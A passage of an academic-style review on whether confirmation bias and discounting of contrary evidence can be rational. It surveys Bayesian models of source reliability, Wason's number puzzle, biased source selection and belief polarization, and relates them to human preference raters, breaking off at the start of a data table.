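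In the chapter *Testimony* (2003), Bovens and Hartmann discuss a stranger effect, "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning. When several independent witnesses give the same report, it can inspire more confidence if it was initially less plausible. Suppose each witness is equally likely to be reliable or to pick a suspect at random. With two suspects, the probability that the person named by one witness is guilty is 0.75, and it rises to 0.90 if a second witness names the same person. With 100 suspects, the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.99. Two people guessing at random would hardly ever pick the same person out of 100, so agreement between witnesses is much better evidence that they know something than it is with two suspects.

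In Bovens and Hartmann's model, the worst a judge can conclude about a source is that it is guessing, and so its reports should be ignored. Erik Olsson's model lets a source's probability of being right take any value from 0 to 1, so a source can be worse than chance, and a judge who has often disagreed with it may come to treat its word as evidence for the opposite. *Formal models of source reliability* compares the two models through simulations and finds surprising similarities as well as relevant differences. It concludes that important questions about how people ought to treat testimony remain unresolved. In both models, a judge can infer competence from agreement, but how far the judge should take that inference depends on assumptions that the judge may have no way to check.

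### Testing sources against faulty reasoning

This reasoning assumes that the judge's beliefs are a reliable guide to the truth. If they aren't, the same updating leads the judge to trust the wrong sources. Suppose a perfect source contradicts a judge on three unrelated misconceptions, each of which the judge believes with probability 0.9. If the judge starts with even odds between a perfect source and one that is right 70 per cent of the time, Bayes' rule lowers the probability that the source is perfect to about 2.5 per cent.

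A much smaller fault can have a large effect. Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, model people who follow a long series of issues in the news, such as how well masks work or how much fraud occurred in an election, without ever learning the truth about any of them. They can check each source's reports only against their own reasoning, which draws on experience and introspection and is only weakly related to the truth. They are sure that this reasoning is unbiased, though it may lean towards one political side.

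In this model, the accuracy of a source, or of the person's own reasoning, is its correlation with the truth. Its bias is its correlation with a party line, which in the main case is unrelated to the truth. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. If the person's errors and the source's errors have nothing else in common, the correlation between their conclusions is

(person's accuracy × source's accuracy) + (person's bias × source's bias)

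The person believes their bias is zero, so they attribute all of this correlation to the truth. If they know how accurate their own reasoning is, they estimate the source's accuracy by dividing by it:

apparent accuracy = source's accuracy + (person's bias / person's accuracy) × source's bias

Suppose someone's reasoning has an accuracy of 0.1 and a bias of 0.07, so that the party line explains only half of one per cent of the variation in their conclusions. To them, a source that always repeats the party line and has no relationship to the truth will appear to have an accuracy of 0.7. A neutral source with a real accuracy of 0.5 will appear to have that same accuracy, so they will trust it less than the source that repeats the party line.

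The small bias has such a large effect because the person's reasoning is weak. Someone who knows they are a poor judge of an issue expects even an excellent source to match their conclusions only slightly more often than chance, so they treat agreement slightly above chance as strong evidence of accuracy. If their reasoning had an accuracy of 0.7 and the same bias of 0.07, the partisan source would appear to have an accuracy of only 0.1.

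Noise alone does not cause this problem. Gentzkow and colleagues show that an unbiased person who knows how accurate their own reasoning is will eventually learn how accurate each source is, however noisy that reasoning is. A biased person becomes surer of the wrong ranking as they observe more. They may also come to overestimate the accuracy of their own reasoning, because the sources they trust keep confirming it. People who suspect they are biased still make these mistakes if they consider only very small biases possible. An earlier model of news outlets by Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006) uses a closely related inference, but it is essentially static and doesn't explain how misplaced trust persists.

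Whether agreement is evidence of competence therefore depends mainly on whether the rater's errors lean the same way as the source's. A rater who is merely uncertain about physiology can learn something from whether an answer fits their beliefs, but one who picked up a myth from the same places as the answer's author will mistake a shared error for competence. Consulting a wider range of sources may not correct this, because in the model, people who see every source can disagree about as much as people who see only those on their own side, and sometimes more.

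## Is it rational to look for evidence that would confirm what one believes?

Raters who can look things up, instead of only reading the two answers they are given, have to decide what evidence to look for. A common complaint about human reasoning is that people look for evidence that supports what they already believe. Much of that complaint goes back to a puzzle about three numbers.

### Wason's number puzzle

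Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a simple rule. To discover it, they proposed other sets of three numbers, wrote down why they chose each one, and learned whether it followed the rule. They were to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

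One first-year student tried the sets 8, 10, 12; 14, 16, 18; 20, 22, 24; and 1, 3, 5. All four followed the rule, and she announced that it was to start with any number and add two each time. The sets fit both her rule and the true one, so she could not tell from the answers which was right. She could have found out by trying 2, 4, 7, which breaks her rule but follows the true one.

Only six students were right when they first announced a rule, while 22 were wrong and one never announced a rule. The six had proposed eight sets on average, against fewer than four for the 22, and had tried many more sets that did not fit the rules they had in mind. More than half the time, students who had just heard that their rule was wrong still proposed another set that fitted it.

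Wason read this as a failure of reasoning. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he held that no number of confirming cases can prove a general rule, while a single counterexample can refute it, so a good tester looks for counterexamples. He concluded that very few intelligent young adults spontaneously test their beliefs when a task doesn't look scientific. But he had designed the puzzle so that confirming evidence alone would almost certainly mislead. The true rule is broader than the rules that come to mind, so people can keep finding sets that fit both their own rule and the true one.

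### When a positive test is the better test

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argue that the students were using a strategy that often works well. A *positive test* checks a case that should have some property if the hypothesis is true, and a *negative test* checks a case that shouldn't. Either can refute the hypothesis. Popper advised running the test most likely to prove oneself wrong, which may well be a positive test.

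Suppose 50 of the 1,000 mushroom species in a region are poisonous. A collector's rule for spotting them flags 50 species, of which 30 are poisonous. The rule therefore raises 20 false alarms and misses 20 poisonous species. Testing a flagged species in a laboratory has a 20 in 50 chance of exposing an error, or 40 per cent, while testing an unflagged one has a 20 in 950 chance, or about 2 per cent. The rule makes equal numbers of both errors, but the missed species are among a much larger group.

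More generally, let t be the share of cases that have the property. If the hypothesis picks out about the same share, then

chance that a positive test refutes it / chance that a negative test refutes it = (1 − t) / t

With t = 0.05 the ratio is 19, and it is above 1 whenever fewer than half the cases have the property. Klayman and Ha think this is usually the case, since people mostly form hypotheses about uncommon things, such as who will develop a particular disease.

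The formula fails when the hypothesis covers too many or too few cases, as it did in Wason's puzzle. About one in six sets of three numbers is in increasing order, so the property is fairly uncommon, but "add two each time" covers only a tiny fraction of those sets. Similarly, a collector whose rule flagged just 30 species, all of them poisonous, could test flagged mushrooms forever without finding a mistake. Only tests among the other 970 species could reveal the 20 poisonous ones the rule missed. If the rule were too broad, and flagged 100 species including all 50 poisonous ones, only tests of flagged mushrooms could refute it. A tester usually can't know whether their rule is too narrow or too broad.

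Which cases to test also depends on how harmful each mistake would be. A collector who plans to eat the unflagged mushrooms should test some of them, even if only 2 per cent of the tests find an error.

Changing the labels can make positive testing work even in Wason's puzzle. Klayman and Ha describe a 1980 experiment by Ryan Tweney and colleagues, who kept the same rule but called sets that followed it DAX and all other sets MED. Participants treated DAX and MED as two hypotheses and ran positive tests of both. They ran even fewer negative tests than usual but did much better at finding the rule. Klayman and Ha conclude that people fall back on positive testing when they lack specific information or the task is demanding, and may keep using it where it works badly.

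### Many hypotheses at once

Finding the right hypothesis is a slightly different goal from refuting one. Navarro and Perfors (2011), in *Hypothesis generation, sparse categories, and the positive test strategy*, consider someone who has many possible rules to choose between and can ask whether particular cases follow the true one. The best question is one whose answer would be yes under half of the remaining rules. If there are 32 equally likely rules, this question halves the candidates whatever the answer, which gives one bit of information. A question whose answer would be yes under only one rule gives about 0.2 bits on average.

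If most rules cover only a minority of cases, fewer than half of them will usually predict a yes to a question chosen at random. People who can keep only one or two rules in mind can ask better questions by picking cases where those rules predict a yes, even if the rules allow some exceptions. This helps less as they eliminate candidates, and once they can keep all the remaining rules in mind, they should ask questions that split those rules in half.

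A stronger result holds when every hypothesis predicts exactly one next event. Austerweil and Griffiths (2011) prove in *Seeking confirmation is rational for deterministic hypotheses* that asking about the event predicted by one's favourite hypothesis is then the best way both to gain information and to refute that hypothesis.

Suppose a sequence begins 2, 4, and someone assigns a probability of 0.5 to the rule "add two" (next number 6), 0.3 to "double" (8) and 0.2 to "square" (16). Asking "Is it 6?" yields 1 bit of information on average, compared with 0.88 bits for "Is it 8?" and 0.72 for "Is it 16?". It is also the question most likely to refute "add two", with a probability of 0.5. Asking about 8 refutes "add two" only if the answer is yes, which has a probability of 0.3.

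The proof assumes that people predict events according to Bayes' rule and test the hypothesis they consider most probable. Austerweil and Griffiths report four experiments with number sequences that support both assumptions. However, their result does not show that Wason's students were rational, because infinitely many sets of numbers fit the rule "increasing numbers".

### When evidence takes time

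Real searches usually involve more than one question, and the searcher has to decide when to stop. *Optimal Dynamic Information Acquisition* (Zhong, 2022) models someone who can design any test and stop at any time. Learning faster takes disproportionately more resources, and a later reward is worth less than an earlier one. The best policy is to look for a rare but strong signal that the currently most likely possibility is true, and to act as soon as it arrives. For example, a firm choosing between technologies should put its favourite through a difficult test and adopt it if it passes.

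This kind of search can weaken the belief. Each day without a pass is mild evidence against the favourite technology, so the firm becomes less confident in it, makes the test harder and less frequent, and may eventually decide that another is more promising.

Confirmation is best here because of how people value delayed rewards. In Zhong's model, all the strategies are equally fast on average, but some have more variable finishing times. Suppose each year of delay reduces the value of a reward by 20 per cent. A reward of 1 that is certain to arrive in five years is worth 0.33 today. One that is equally likely to arrive in one year or nine is worth 0.47, despite the same average wait. Looking directly for confirmation gives the best chance of finishing early, at the risk of a very long wait. If each day of delay instead reduces the reward's value by a fixed amount, every strategy in the model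 does equally well.

### Choosing between slanted sources

Most people cannot design their own tests and are more likely to choose between existing sources, such as two newspapers with opposite leanings. Someone might read the newspaper that shares their politics to check whether it has admitted that the other side is right, rather than to confirm their beliefs, because it will admit this only when the evidence is overwhelming. In the model from *Optimal Dynamic Allocation of Attention* (Che and Mierendorff, 2018), the best choice is to read the like-minded source, read the opposing one, or act without reading either, depending on how sure the person already is.

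Suppose a reader gives a claim a probability of 0.7. A friendly newspaper reports the claim as true whenever it is true, and half the time when it is false. A reader who trusts this newspaper will be right 85 per cent of the time. An opposing newspaper reports the claim as false whenever it is false, and half the time when it is true. When it reports the claim as false, the claim is still slightly more likely to be true (35 per cent of all cases) than false (30 per cent), so the reader should ignore the report and keep believing the claim. They will then be right 70 per cent of the time, the same as if they had read nothing.

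*Audi Alteram Partem* (Montanari and Nunnari, 2019) reaches the same conclusion for any two equally reliable sources of this kind. The opposing source is the better choice only if it is reliable enough to make up for its slant. In the example, it would have to misreport true claims less than about 21 per cent of the time.

The advice reverses when sources mislead by staying silent. Suppose the friendly newspaper reveals the truth 90 per cent of the time when the claim is true and 60 per cent when it is false, and otherwise prints nothing. The opposing newspaper has these rates swapped. A reader who reasons correctly will be right 93 per cent of the time with the friendly newspaper and 97 per cent with the opposing one. If the claim were false, the opposing newspaper would probably have reported that, so its silence suggests that the claim is true.

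In *How Do People Choose Between Biased Information Sources*, Charness, Oprea and Yuksel (2018) tested whether people notice this difference. Participants chose between two sources whose slants they could see, and earned money for guessing whether a hidden state was "green" or "orange". Participants who always chose the source slanted towards their prior were as common as those who always chose the best source. About half as many always chose the source slanted against their prior. Compared with following the prior alone, the best sources improved the accuracy of guesses about seven times as much as the others did.

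These participants had no reason to care about the colour and knew how reliable each source was, so wishful thinking and misplaced trust can't explain their choices. Many thought they were following a good strategy. Charness and colleagues attribute the mistakes to the difficulty of working out what one can learn from a slanted source. Participants who did worse on reasoning tests were more likely to make these mistakes.

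### Can biased learning improve choices?

Some researchers defend a confirmatory bias even when a person sees all the evidence. Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz (2022), in *A normative account of confirmation bias during reinforcement learning*, simulated an agent that repeatedly chooses between two options and then sees what both would have paid. It keeps an estimate V of each option's value and revises it after every payout R:

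new V = V + α(R − V)

The *learning rate*, α, sets how far each result moves the estimate. An agent with a confirmatory bias uses a higher rate when a result supports its choice, because the chosen option did better than expected or the other option did worse than expected.

This makes the estimates inaccurate. Suppose the options pay 1 with probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35, and otherwise nothing. If the agent always chooses the better one and uses learning rates of 0.35 for supporting results and 0.15 for contrary ones, its estimates will settle at averages of about 0.81 and 0.19, so it will estimate the gap between the options at about 0.62 when the true gap is 0.30.

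The exaggeration is useful if the agent sometimes chooses at random, especially when the options seem close. With a typical amount of noise for these simulations (a setting of 0.2), an agent with accurate estimates picks the better option 82 per cent of the time, and one with exaggerated estimates 96 per cent of the time. Lefebvre and colleagues found that the bias brought no gain without noise, but that at three increasing levels of noise the biased agent earned 1.6, 4.6 and 5.5 per cent more than an agent whose learning rule is best for noiseless choices.

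The bias can also entrench a mistake. If the agent always chose the worse option, its estimates would settle at about 0.56 for that option and 0.44 for the better one. In one of the researchers' examples, a moderate bias led to better choices than no bias or a severe one. The benefit depends on repeated choices with feedback, which preference raters lack.

### What would make it a bias?

Jess Whittlestone's doctoral thesis, *The importance of making assumptions: why confirmation is not necessarily a bias* (2017), re-examines the findings that psychologists often cite as evidence of confirmation bias. Whittlestone came to think that most were much less convincing than they first seemed. In many of the studies, researchers never stated what standard of rationality people had failed to meet or what a better judgement would have been. Some of the behaviour could also be rational under slightly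 different assumptions.

On this view, a critic has to say what the person was trying to achieve and how they could have achieved it better with the time and attention they had. Whittlestone also points out that being more open-minded is not always an improvement, because nobody can reason without assumptions, and setting one's beliefs aside to consider alternatives takes a great deal of mental effort, if it is possible at all.

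The thesis allows for real mistakes, since it concludes only that the influence of prior beliefs may be useful in a range of situations. The experiment by Charness and colleagues meets the thesis's standard for a mistake, because the goal was clear, the best choice was known, and many participants missed it. Wason's students arguably made a mistake too, though not necessarily in the sets they chose. They were told to wait until they were highly confident before announcing a rule, but 22 of them announced a wrong one after fewer than four sets on average.

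Even a sensible search can lead to overconfidence if the searcher forgets how they selected the evidence. Suppose someone gives a claim a probability of 70 per cent, looks up only the studies that support it, and finds six. Each study independently had a 60 per cent chance of reaching the right conclusion, so taken alone, the six multiply the odds by 1.5⁶, or about 11, and raise the probability to 96 per cent. But if the person knows that there are ten studies and that the search would have found every supportive one, they can infer that the other four went against the claim. The odds should then rise by a factor of only 1.5², or 2.25, which gives a probability of 84 per cent.

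Charness and colleagues cite experiments by Benjamin Enke and others in which many participants made this kind of mistake by neglecting missing information. Kwon, Murdock and Vautrey (2019) call this selection neglect. They suspected that people might take advantage of it by choosing sources that would lead them to the beliefs they prefer, and participants in their experiment did so.

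## Is it rational to judge contrary evidence more harshly?

People weighing evidence on both sides of a question often judge whatever contradicts them more harshly. The Slate Star Codex blog post *Confirmation Bias As Misfire Of Normal Bayesian Reasoning* gives a case where this looks harmless. Someone in Berkeley, California, believes a friend who says a coyote walked past her house. If the same friend reports a polar bear, they assume she is mistaken, lying or hallucinating.

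A listener who believes a woman's report of a coyote but doubts her report of a polar bear may be giving her word the same weight both times. Suppose her report is 1,000 times as probable if the animal was there as if it wasn't. If the odds of a coyote were 1 to 100 beforehand, they become 10 to 1. If the odds of a polar bear were 1 to 10 million, they become 1 to 10,000. The listener should still doubt the polar bear, but a little less than before. Slate Star Codex says that people who reject good evidence go wrong by starting with too strong a prior and shifting it too little.

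### Counting the prior twice

A judge can rationally let the prior settle the verdict, as in the polar bear example. They can also rationally trust a source less because it disagrees with the prior, as exact joint updating of claim and source requires. It is a mistake, however, to then use that lowered trust to decide how much the same report should change their belief in the claim.

In the earlier example, the judge has a prior of 0.9 and the source is either perfect or 70 per cent accurate. One contradiction should leave the probability that the source is perfect at 0.23 and belief in the claim at 0.61. If the judge instead marks the source down to 0.23 first and then weighs the same report, the source seems about 77 per cent accurate instead of 85. The report then lowers the odds of the claim by a factor of 3.3 instead of 5.7, and belief falls only to 0.73. The source looks worse only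 because the judge already believed the claim, so the judge's prior has weakened the evidence against that claim.

A judge who does the same when the source agrees ends at 0.98, much as before. This judge expects consulting the source to raise their belief from 0.90 to 0.93, which fails the no-expected-drift test. The effect is larger with balanced evidence. If two such sources disagree, their reports should cancel and leave the belief at 0.9. But a judge who first adjusts each source's weight moves from 0.9 to 0.95, and one who started at 0.1 moves to 0.05.

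Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper made this distinction in 1979, after an experiment in which students who supported or opposed the death penalty read the same two conflicting studies, and both groups said they had become surer of their views. Pilgrim, Sanborn and colleagues (2024) recount in *Confirmation bias emerges from an approximation to Bayesian reasoning* that Lord and his co-authors did not object to the students' lower opinion of the unwelcome study, but did object to their then using the marked-down evidence to strengthen the belief that had justified marking it down. Alan Gerber and Donald Green later expressed this as a formula, in which a politician's supporters multiply the strength of any evidence of corruption by a factor below 1 before applying Bayes' rule.

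### Does closer scrutiny find real flaws?

People usually read unwelcome studies more closely rather than ignore them, and the philosopher Kelly (2008), in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, thinks this can make their resistance reasonable. He imagines two versions of Cebes, a character in Plato, listening to Socrates argue that the soul is immortal. One reasons that the conclusion is false, so the argument must have a flaw somewhere, and stops there. The other has the same suspicion, but it leads him to check the argument until he finds a word used in two senses. His prior explains why he looked, but he rejects the argument because of the equivocation, which would be just as good a reason for someone who believed in immortality to reject it.

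The Cebes who stops early reasons in a way that Saul Kripke turned into a puzzle. If I am justified in believing something, I seem justified in believing that any evidence against it is misleading, and so in ignoring such evidence when it turns up. The usual answer, from Gilbert Harman, is that the new evidence may remove the justification I relied on to dismiss it.

When people scrutinise statistics, they weaken the evidence mainly by finding other explanations for it. Suppose a state with the death penalty has a lower murder rate than its neighbour. If the penalty deters murder, such comparisons would show a lower rate eight times in ten, and if it doesn't, five times in ten. The finding favours deterrence by a factor of 1.6. A sceptic looks further and notices that states with the penalty tend to have older populations, so the comparison would show a lower rate seven times in ten even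 without deterrence. This reduces the factor to 1.14 for the sceptic, while a believer, who has no reason to look further, leaves it at 1.6.

If two readers see equally strong studies for and against a claim, and each gives more weight to the study that fits their belief, a believer who starts at 0.7 will end at 0.77 and a sceptic who starts at 0.3 will end at 0.23, even though neither has misread anything.

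Kelly's argument assumes that how strongly a fact supports a hypothesis depends on which rival explanations one has thought of. That seems right for people, but an ideal Bayesian reasoner has every hypothesis in mind from the start and so can never discover a new one. The argument therefore applies to a kind of learning that the noisy Bayesian rater model leaves out. It also applies only when the explanations are good, so it doesn't justify using a far-fetched story to dismiss an unwelcome result.

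An obvious objection is that the outcome depends on which study the reader saw first, since that study forms the belief that affects how closely they scrutinize later ones. Kelly agrees that the order of evidence shouldn't affect what it is reasonable to believe. But he counts the explanations a person knows about as part of their evidence, so two people who read the same studies in different orders may end up with different evidence because they thought of different explanations.

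He uses the same principle to reject the view, which he finds in Lord, Ross and Lepper, that someone with a well-founded belief is entitled to give contrary studies less weight. His objection is sound against counting the prior twice, because the result then depends on the order of the evidence, but not against exact joint updating, which gives the same result in any order.

Kelly ends with a large concession. People who know that they search harder for flaws on one side, Kelly says, should be less confident in the beliefs that have benefited. Suppose everything you know about a man comes from someone who passes on only the bad things. Your low opinion of him is reasonable until you find out about the filter, and then you have to adjust it. Similarly, a rater who combs through the correction about muscle and fat may find a genuine slip. But if they don't check the muscle-to-fat answer as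 carefully, the slip is weaker evidence about which answer is better than it seems.

### Different background beliefs

Two people can also draw opposite conclusions from the same fact even when they put in equal effort. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) gives the example of two spectators who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and see that white is ahead. The spectator who thinks Smith is playing white concludes that Smith is the stronger player, while the one who thinks Smith is playing black concludes that Jones is.

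For two people to rationally move apart after seeing the same evidence, there must be a third factor besides the claim and the evidence. If the evidence depends only on whether the claim is true, and both people agree on how, they share a likelihood ratio and must move in the same direction. Jern and colleagues prove that the same holds whenever every other factor affects the evidence only through the claim. If a factor affects the evidence by another route, people who disagree about that factor may rationally move apart.

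They apply this to the death penalty experiment. Suppose researchers' own views distort their results, so that a study finds the truth 90 per cent of the time if expert opinion on the subject is correct, but only 50 per cent of the time if it is wrong. Alice thinks there is a 0.8 probability that the penalty deters murder and, separately, a 0.8 probability that experts think it doesn't. Bob believes the opposite on both points. Both then read one study on each side.

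The probability of two conflicting studies in a given order is 0.25 if the experts are wrong and 0.09 if they are right, so the conflict is evidence that the experts are wrong. Alice takes this to mean that the penalty probably deters murder, and her belief that it does rises to 0.88. Bob takes it to mean the opposite, and his falls to 0.12.

Two studies against deterrence would have cut Alice's belief to 0.54, and two in favour would have raised it to 0.96. Averaged over everything she might have read, her belief stays at 0.8, so she isn't protecting it.

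The weakness of this explanation is that it requires both sides to believe that the experts are against them, and nobody measured whether they did. Jern and colleagues say that their explanations may be wrong and claim only that the original data don't rule them out. They also acknowledge that these explanations don't account for later studies in which only people with strong views moved apart. When they assigned random probabilities to suitable three-factor models, between 5 and 12 per cent of the models produced divergence, so it doesn't require a very unusual choice of numbers.

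Their own experiment controlled background beliefs by telling online participants how common four invented diseases were, then giving them two contradictory test results. Among participants reminded that the two tests could not both be right, 43 per cent grew surer of their first diagnosis when Bayes' rule implied they should, compared with 22 per cent in a control group for whom it implied no change. Many people in both groups still responded in ways the rule doesn't support.

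For raters, the most important case is where the other factor is the source's reliability. Pilgrim and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis by Leah Henderson and Alexander Gebharter, who found that people can then rationally move apart only if they start with different opinions of both the source and the claim. Two raters with no reason to trust one anonymous answer over the other don't meet that condition. Where the condition does hold, more evidence may not bring people together. *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* concludes that even an endless stream of shared evidence doesn't guarantee that ideally rational people avoid polarising.

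### Can rational people see their own drift coming?

Alice could not have predicted which way the studies would move her, but in ordinary life people often can predict how their opinions will change. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen was choosing between graduate study at Harvard and at Oxford, and had no view on a distinction that most Oxford students accepted and most Harvard students rejected. He could tell which view he would probably come to hold at each, though the choice of university was no evidence about the distinction. *Rational Polarization* (Dorst, 2023) uses this case to argue that explanations like Jern's leave out this predictability, which most needs explaining. In ordinary Bayesian models, people cannot expect their confidence in a claim to rise or fall on average.

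Dorst defends such drift by appealing to *ambiguous evidence*, which leaves people rationally unsure how confident they should be. In one kind of puzzle, you see a string of letters with gaps and have to judge whether any English word fits. If you find one, you know the answer. If you don't, there may be no such word or you may have missed it, so Dorst thinks you should stay near 50 per cent. Your confidence that a word fits therefore rises a lot after a success and falls only a little after a failure. Over many puzzles, your average confidence will predictably rise, even though each search can be expected to make you more accurate.

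An invented example shows where the argument might fail. Suppose half the puzzles have a solution and you find half of those solutions, so you succeed on a quarter of the puzzles. You start out 50 per cent confident that each puzzle has a solution, then rise to 100 per cent if you find one and drop to 45 per cent if you don't. Your average confidence drifts up to 59 per cent, although only half the puzzles can be solved. Even so, your average squared error, the squared gap between your confidence and the truth, falls from 0.250 to 0.177. But only a third of the puzzles you fail on have a solution, so dropping to 33 per cent would reduce the error further, to 0.167, and keep your average confidence at 50 per cent.

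Dorst replies by rejecting an assumption. According to *Polarization is not (standard) Bayesian*, ordinary models require that whenever a probability is the rational one to hold, it is also rational to be certain that it is. A person who doubts their own reasoning can't be certain that 33 per cent is right. Such doubt is plausible for an unfamiliar kind of puzzle, but less so for someone who has kept a record of the puzzles they failed to solve and can look up how many had solutions.

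Dorst extends the account to confirmation bias, arguing that prior beliefs can make flaws easier to recognise in opposing arguments than in friendly ones. As in the word puzzle, finding a flaw is much stronger evidence than failing to find one. Dorst and Kelly agree about why people scrutinise unevenly, but Kelly thinks people who foresee the resulting bias must correct for it, while Dorst allows that a foreseeable shift in belief may still be rational. Preference raters get no feedback on which answers were true, so they are closer to Dorst's unsure puzzle-solver than to the one with a track record. That may excuse an individual rater's uneven scrutiny, but it doesn't make the labels more accurate.

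### Is fitting one's other beliefs extra evidence?

Baccini and Hartmann (2022), in *The Myside Bias in Argument Evaluation*, build the bias directly into a formula and then try to justify it. *Myside bias* is their term for giving too much weight to arguments for one's own side and too little to arguments against it. They measure an argument by x, its probability if the claim is false divided by its probability if the claim is true. This is the likelihood ratio for the claim turned upside down, so an x below 1 supports the claim. A person whose prior is b acts on a *perceived likelihood ratio* instead:

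x′ = x × 2(1 − b)^γ / (b^γ + (1 − b)^γ)

γ lies between 0 and 1 and controls how strongly the prior distorts the argument. The distortion is zero at b = 0.5 and grows as b moves away from 0.5, which matches the finding that people with firmer views are more biased.

With b = 0.8 and γ = 0.5, the multiplier is 2/3. An argument that is twice as probable if the claim is true as if it is false seems three times as probable, and raises belief to 0.92 instead of 0.89. A contrary argument of the same strength seems only 1.33 times as probable if the claim is false, and lowers belief to 0.75 instead of 0.67.

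The order of the arguments affects the final value of b, because each argument changes b, and b changes how the person judges the next one. Someone who starts at 0.5 and hears both arguments ends at 0.55 if the supporting one comes first and at 0.45 if the contrary one does.

To justify the formula, Baccini and Hartmann suppose that an argument prompts the person to check whether the claim fits their background beliefs, and that the person finds it does. This fit is a second piece of evidence. If the fit and the argument are independent once we know whether the claim is true, their likelihood ratios multiply, and with suitable probabilities the ratio for the fit equals the multiplier in the formula. For b = 0.8, the claim must have a 67 per cent chance of fitting the background beliefs if it is true and a 45 per cent chance if it is false.

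This would be a good defence if the check were new and could come out either way, but both conditions are doubtful. A prior of 0.8 presumably already reflects those background beliefs in part, and the formula uses the prior itself to set the strength of the supposed new evidence. The formula also leaves out the cases where the claim does not fit. On the figures just given, the person should expect such cases about 37 per cent of the time, and should then drop to 0.70. Including them brings the average back to 0.8 and removes the bias.

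Without them, even irrelevant arguments strengthen the belief. An argument with x = 1 should change nothing, but it moves this person from 0.80 to 0.86, and two more move them to 0.96. Oddly, for a doubter with b = 0.2, the same probabilities make fitting the background beliefs count against the claim, although the paper assumes that it counts in favour. The formula describes the bias neatly, but the justification works only for a person who has learned something new from the check.

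### Mistakes that look like discounting

Other models treat the bias as a mistake from the start. Matthew Rabin and Joel Schrag published one in 1999, and *The Wisdom of the Small Crowd* (Baccini, Christoff and colleagues, 2023) summarises it. In the model, people who lean one way have a fixed probability of misreading a contrary signal as a supporting one, and they then update on what they think they saw.

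Suppose each signal is right 70 per cent of the time and a believer misreads 40 per cent of the contrary ones. If the belief is false, 30 per cent of the signals will still support it, and the believer will misread another 28 per cent as support. They will therefore see support 58 per cent of the time and become more and more confident in the false belief. The same will happen to anyone who misreads more than about 29 per cent of contrary signals, and more evidence will make it worse. A person who knew their own rate of misreading could correct for it by giving apparent support less weight. Baccini and colleagues object that the model is too coarse, because the bias is equally strong whatever the person's prior, and because people in the model can mistake contrary arguments for supporting ones but can't simply give them too little weight.

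In Pilgrim and colleagues' BIASR model (Bayesian updating with an independence approximation and source reliability), a person reads each report correctly and uses Bayes' rule to update their beliefs about the claim and the source together. The error arises because they then store the two results as separate numbers and forget the connection between them.

After a source agrees with you, two possibilities become more likely: that the claim is true and the source is good, and that the claim is false and the source is poor. Someone who remembers only, separately, that the claim is probably true and that the source is probably good underestimates the chance that both beliefs are wrong. When the next report arrives, they use each belief to support the other.

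Pilgrim and colleagues mostly simulate sources that are equally likely to be one of two kinds, those that are right 75 per cent of the time and those that are right half the time. The table shows what two people end up believing under those settings when one source makes five reports in favour of a claim and another makes five against it.

| Belief at the start | Exact updating | Forgetting, supporting source first | Forgetting, contrary source first |
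|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.03 |

Both people become surer in either order. Exact updating would have left their confidence unchanged, since they began with the same opinion of the sources. They would judge a single report from each new source correctly, but the error builds up as reports accumulate. A rater could therefore make this error within one long answer, by losing trust in the answer during the opening paragraph and reading the rest with that lower trust.

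Pilgrim and colleagues regard this as a reasonable response to limited memory. Someone keeping track of 300 yes-or-no questions would need about 10^90 numbers to record every connection between them, but only 600 if they recorded none. This explains why people must forget most connections, but not why they would forget the one between a claim and the source they are currently reading, which takes only four numbers to store. Pilgrim and colleagues point to evidence that people often remember a belief but not where it came from, and to an election simulation in which participants encouraged to memorise information, and so to judge it all together, responded more sensibly to bad news about a favoured candidate.

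### What separates discounting from error

In *The Bias That Divides Us* (2021), the psychologist Keith Stanovich accepts that people may project a prior onto new evidence, letting it affect how credible they find a study, if the prior came from earlier evidence on the question. He doesn't extend this to convictions, which are beliefs people hold as part of a worldview and have not tested. Two people might dismiss a study in which a herbal remedy cured migraines, one because a dozen trials of similar remedies had failed and the other out of contempt for people who use them. Bayes' rule can be applied to either prior, but only the first person has much reason to expect theirs to be calibrated.

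People can easily mistake one kind for the other. The rater who has watched retired athletes lose muscle and gain fat may feel that experience has tested the claim that muscle turns into fat. But the correction predicts the same changes, so those observations don't favour either answer.

If the judge's prior is justified, whether it is rational to discount contrary evidence depends on how the judge updates. The judge should give a contrary report the weight it deserved before its conclusion was known. A lowered opinion of the source should affect other claims and later reports only through a full joint update on the claims and the source's reliability. Reading the same material in a different order should lead to the same belief, unless the new order led the judge to a new explanation. There must have been some result that the judge thought possible and that would have lowered the belief.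 Any flaw the judge counts against a study must also count against a study with the opposite result, and a judge who looked for flaws on only one side must allow for flaws that might have been found on the other.

An observer can seldom tell from people's ratings whether they met these conditions. Tappin and Gadsby (2019), in *Biased Belief in the Bayesian Brain*, point out that many experiments record how convincing people find evidence, not how much it changes their beliefs. Higher ratings for evidence that fits people's beliefs are consistent with Bayesian updating but also with many other ways of thinking, so they are weak evidence for or against it. Tappin and Gadsby suggest measuring how confident people are in their priors and in their assessments of the evidence, which would narrow down what Bayes' rule predicts for them. Preference labels contain much less information, since the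 judge who updated exactly and the one who counted the prior twice would choose the same answer.

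## Do people judge belief-consistent material as the Bayesian model predicts?

Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which people rate arguments or studies that they agree or disagree with. Many follow the death-penalty experiment in Lord, Ross and Lepper's *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979).

### Ratings and beliefs in the death-penalty experiment

Lord and colleagues surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 24 supporters and 24 opponents of capital punishment with strong, consistent views. Each of these 48 students read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. After seeing a card with a study's result, they said how much it had changed their views. They then read about the study's methods, along with criticisms and replies, rated the study, and said again how much their views had changed.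 Every scale ran from −8 to 8.

Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the procedure online in 2014 with 118 people and found much the same pattern.

| | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, 2014 | Opponents, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
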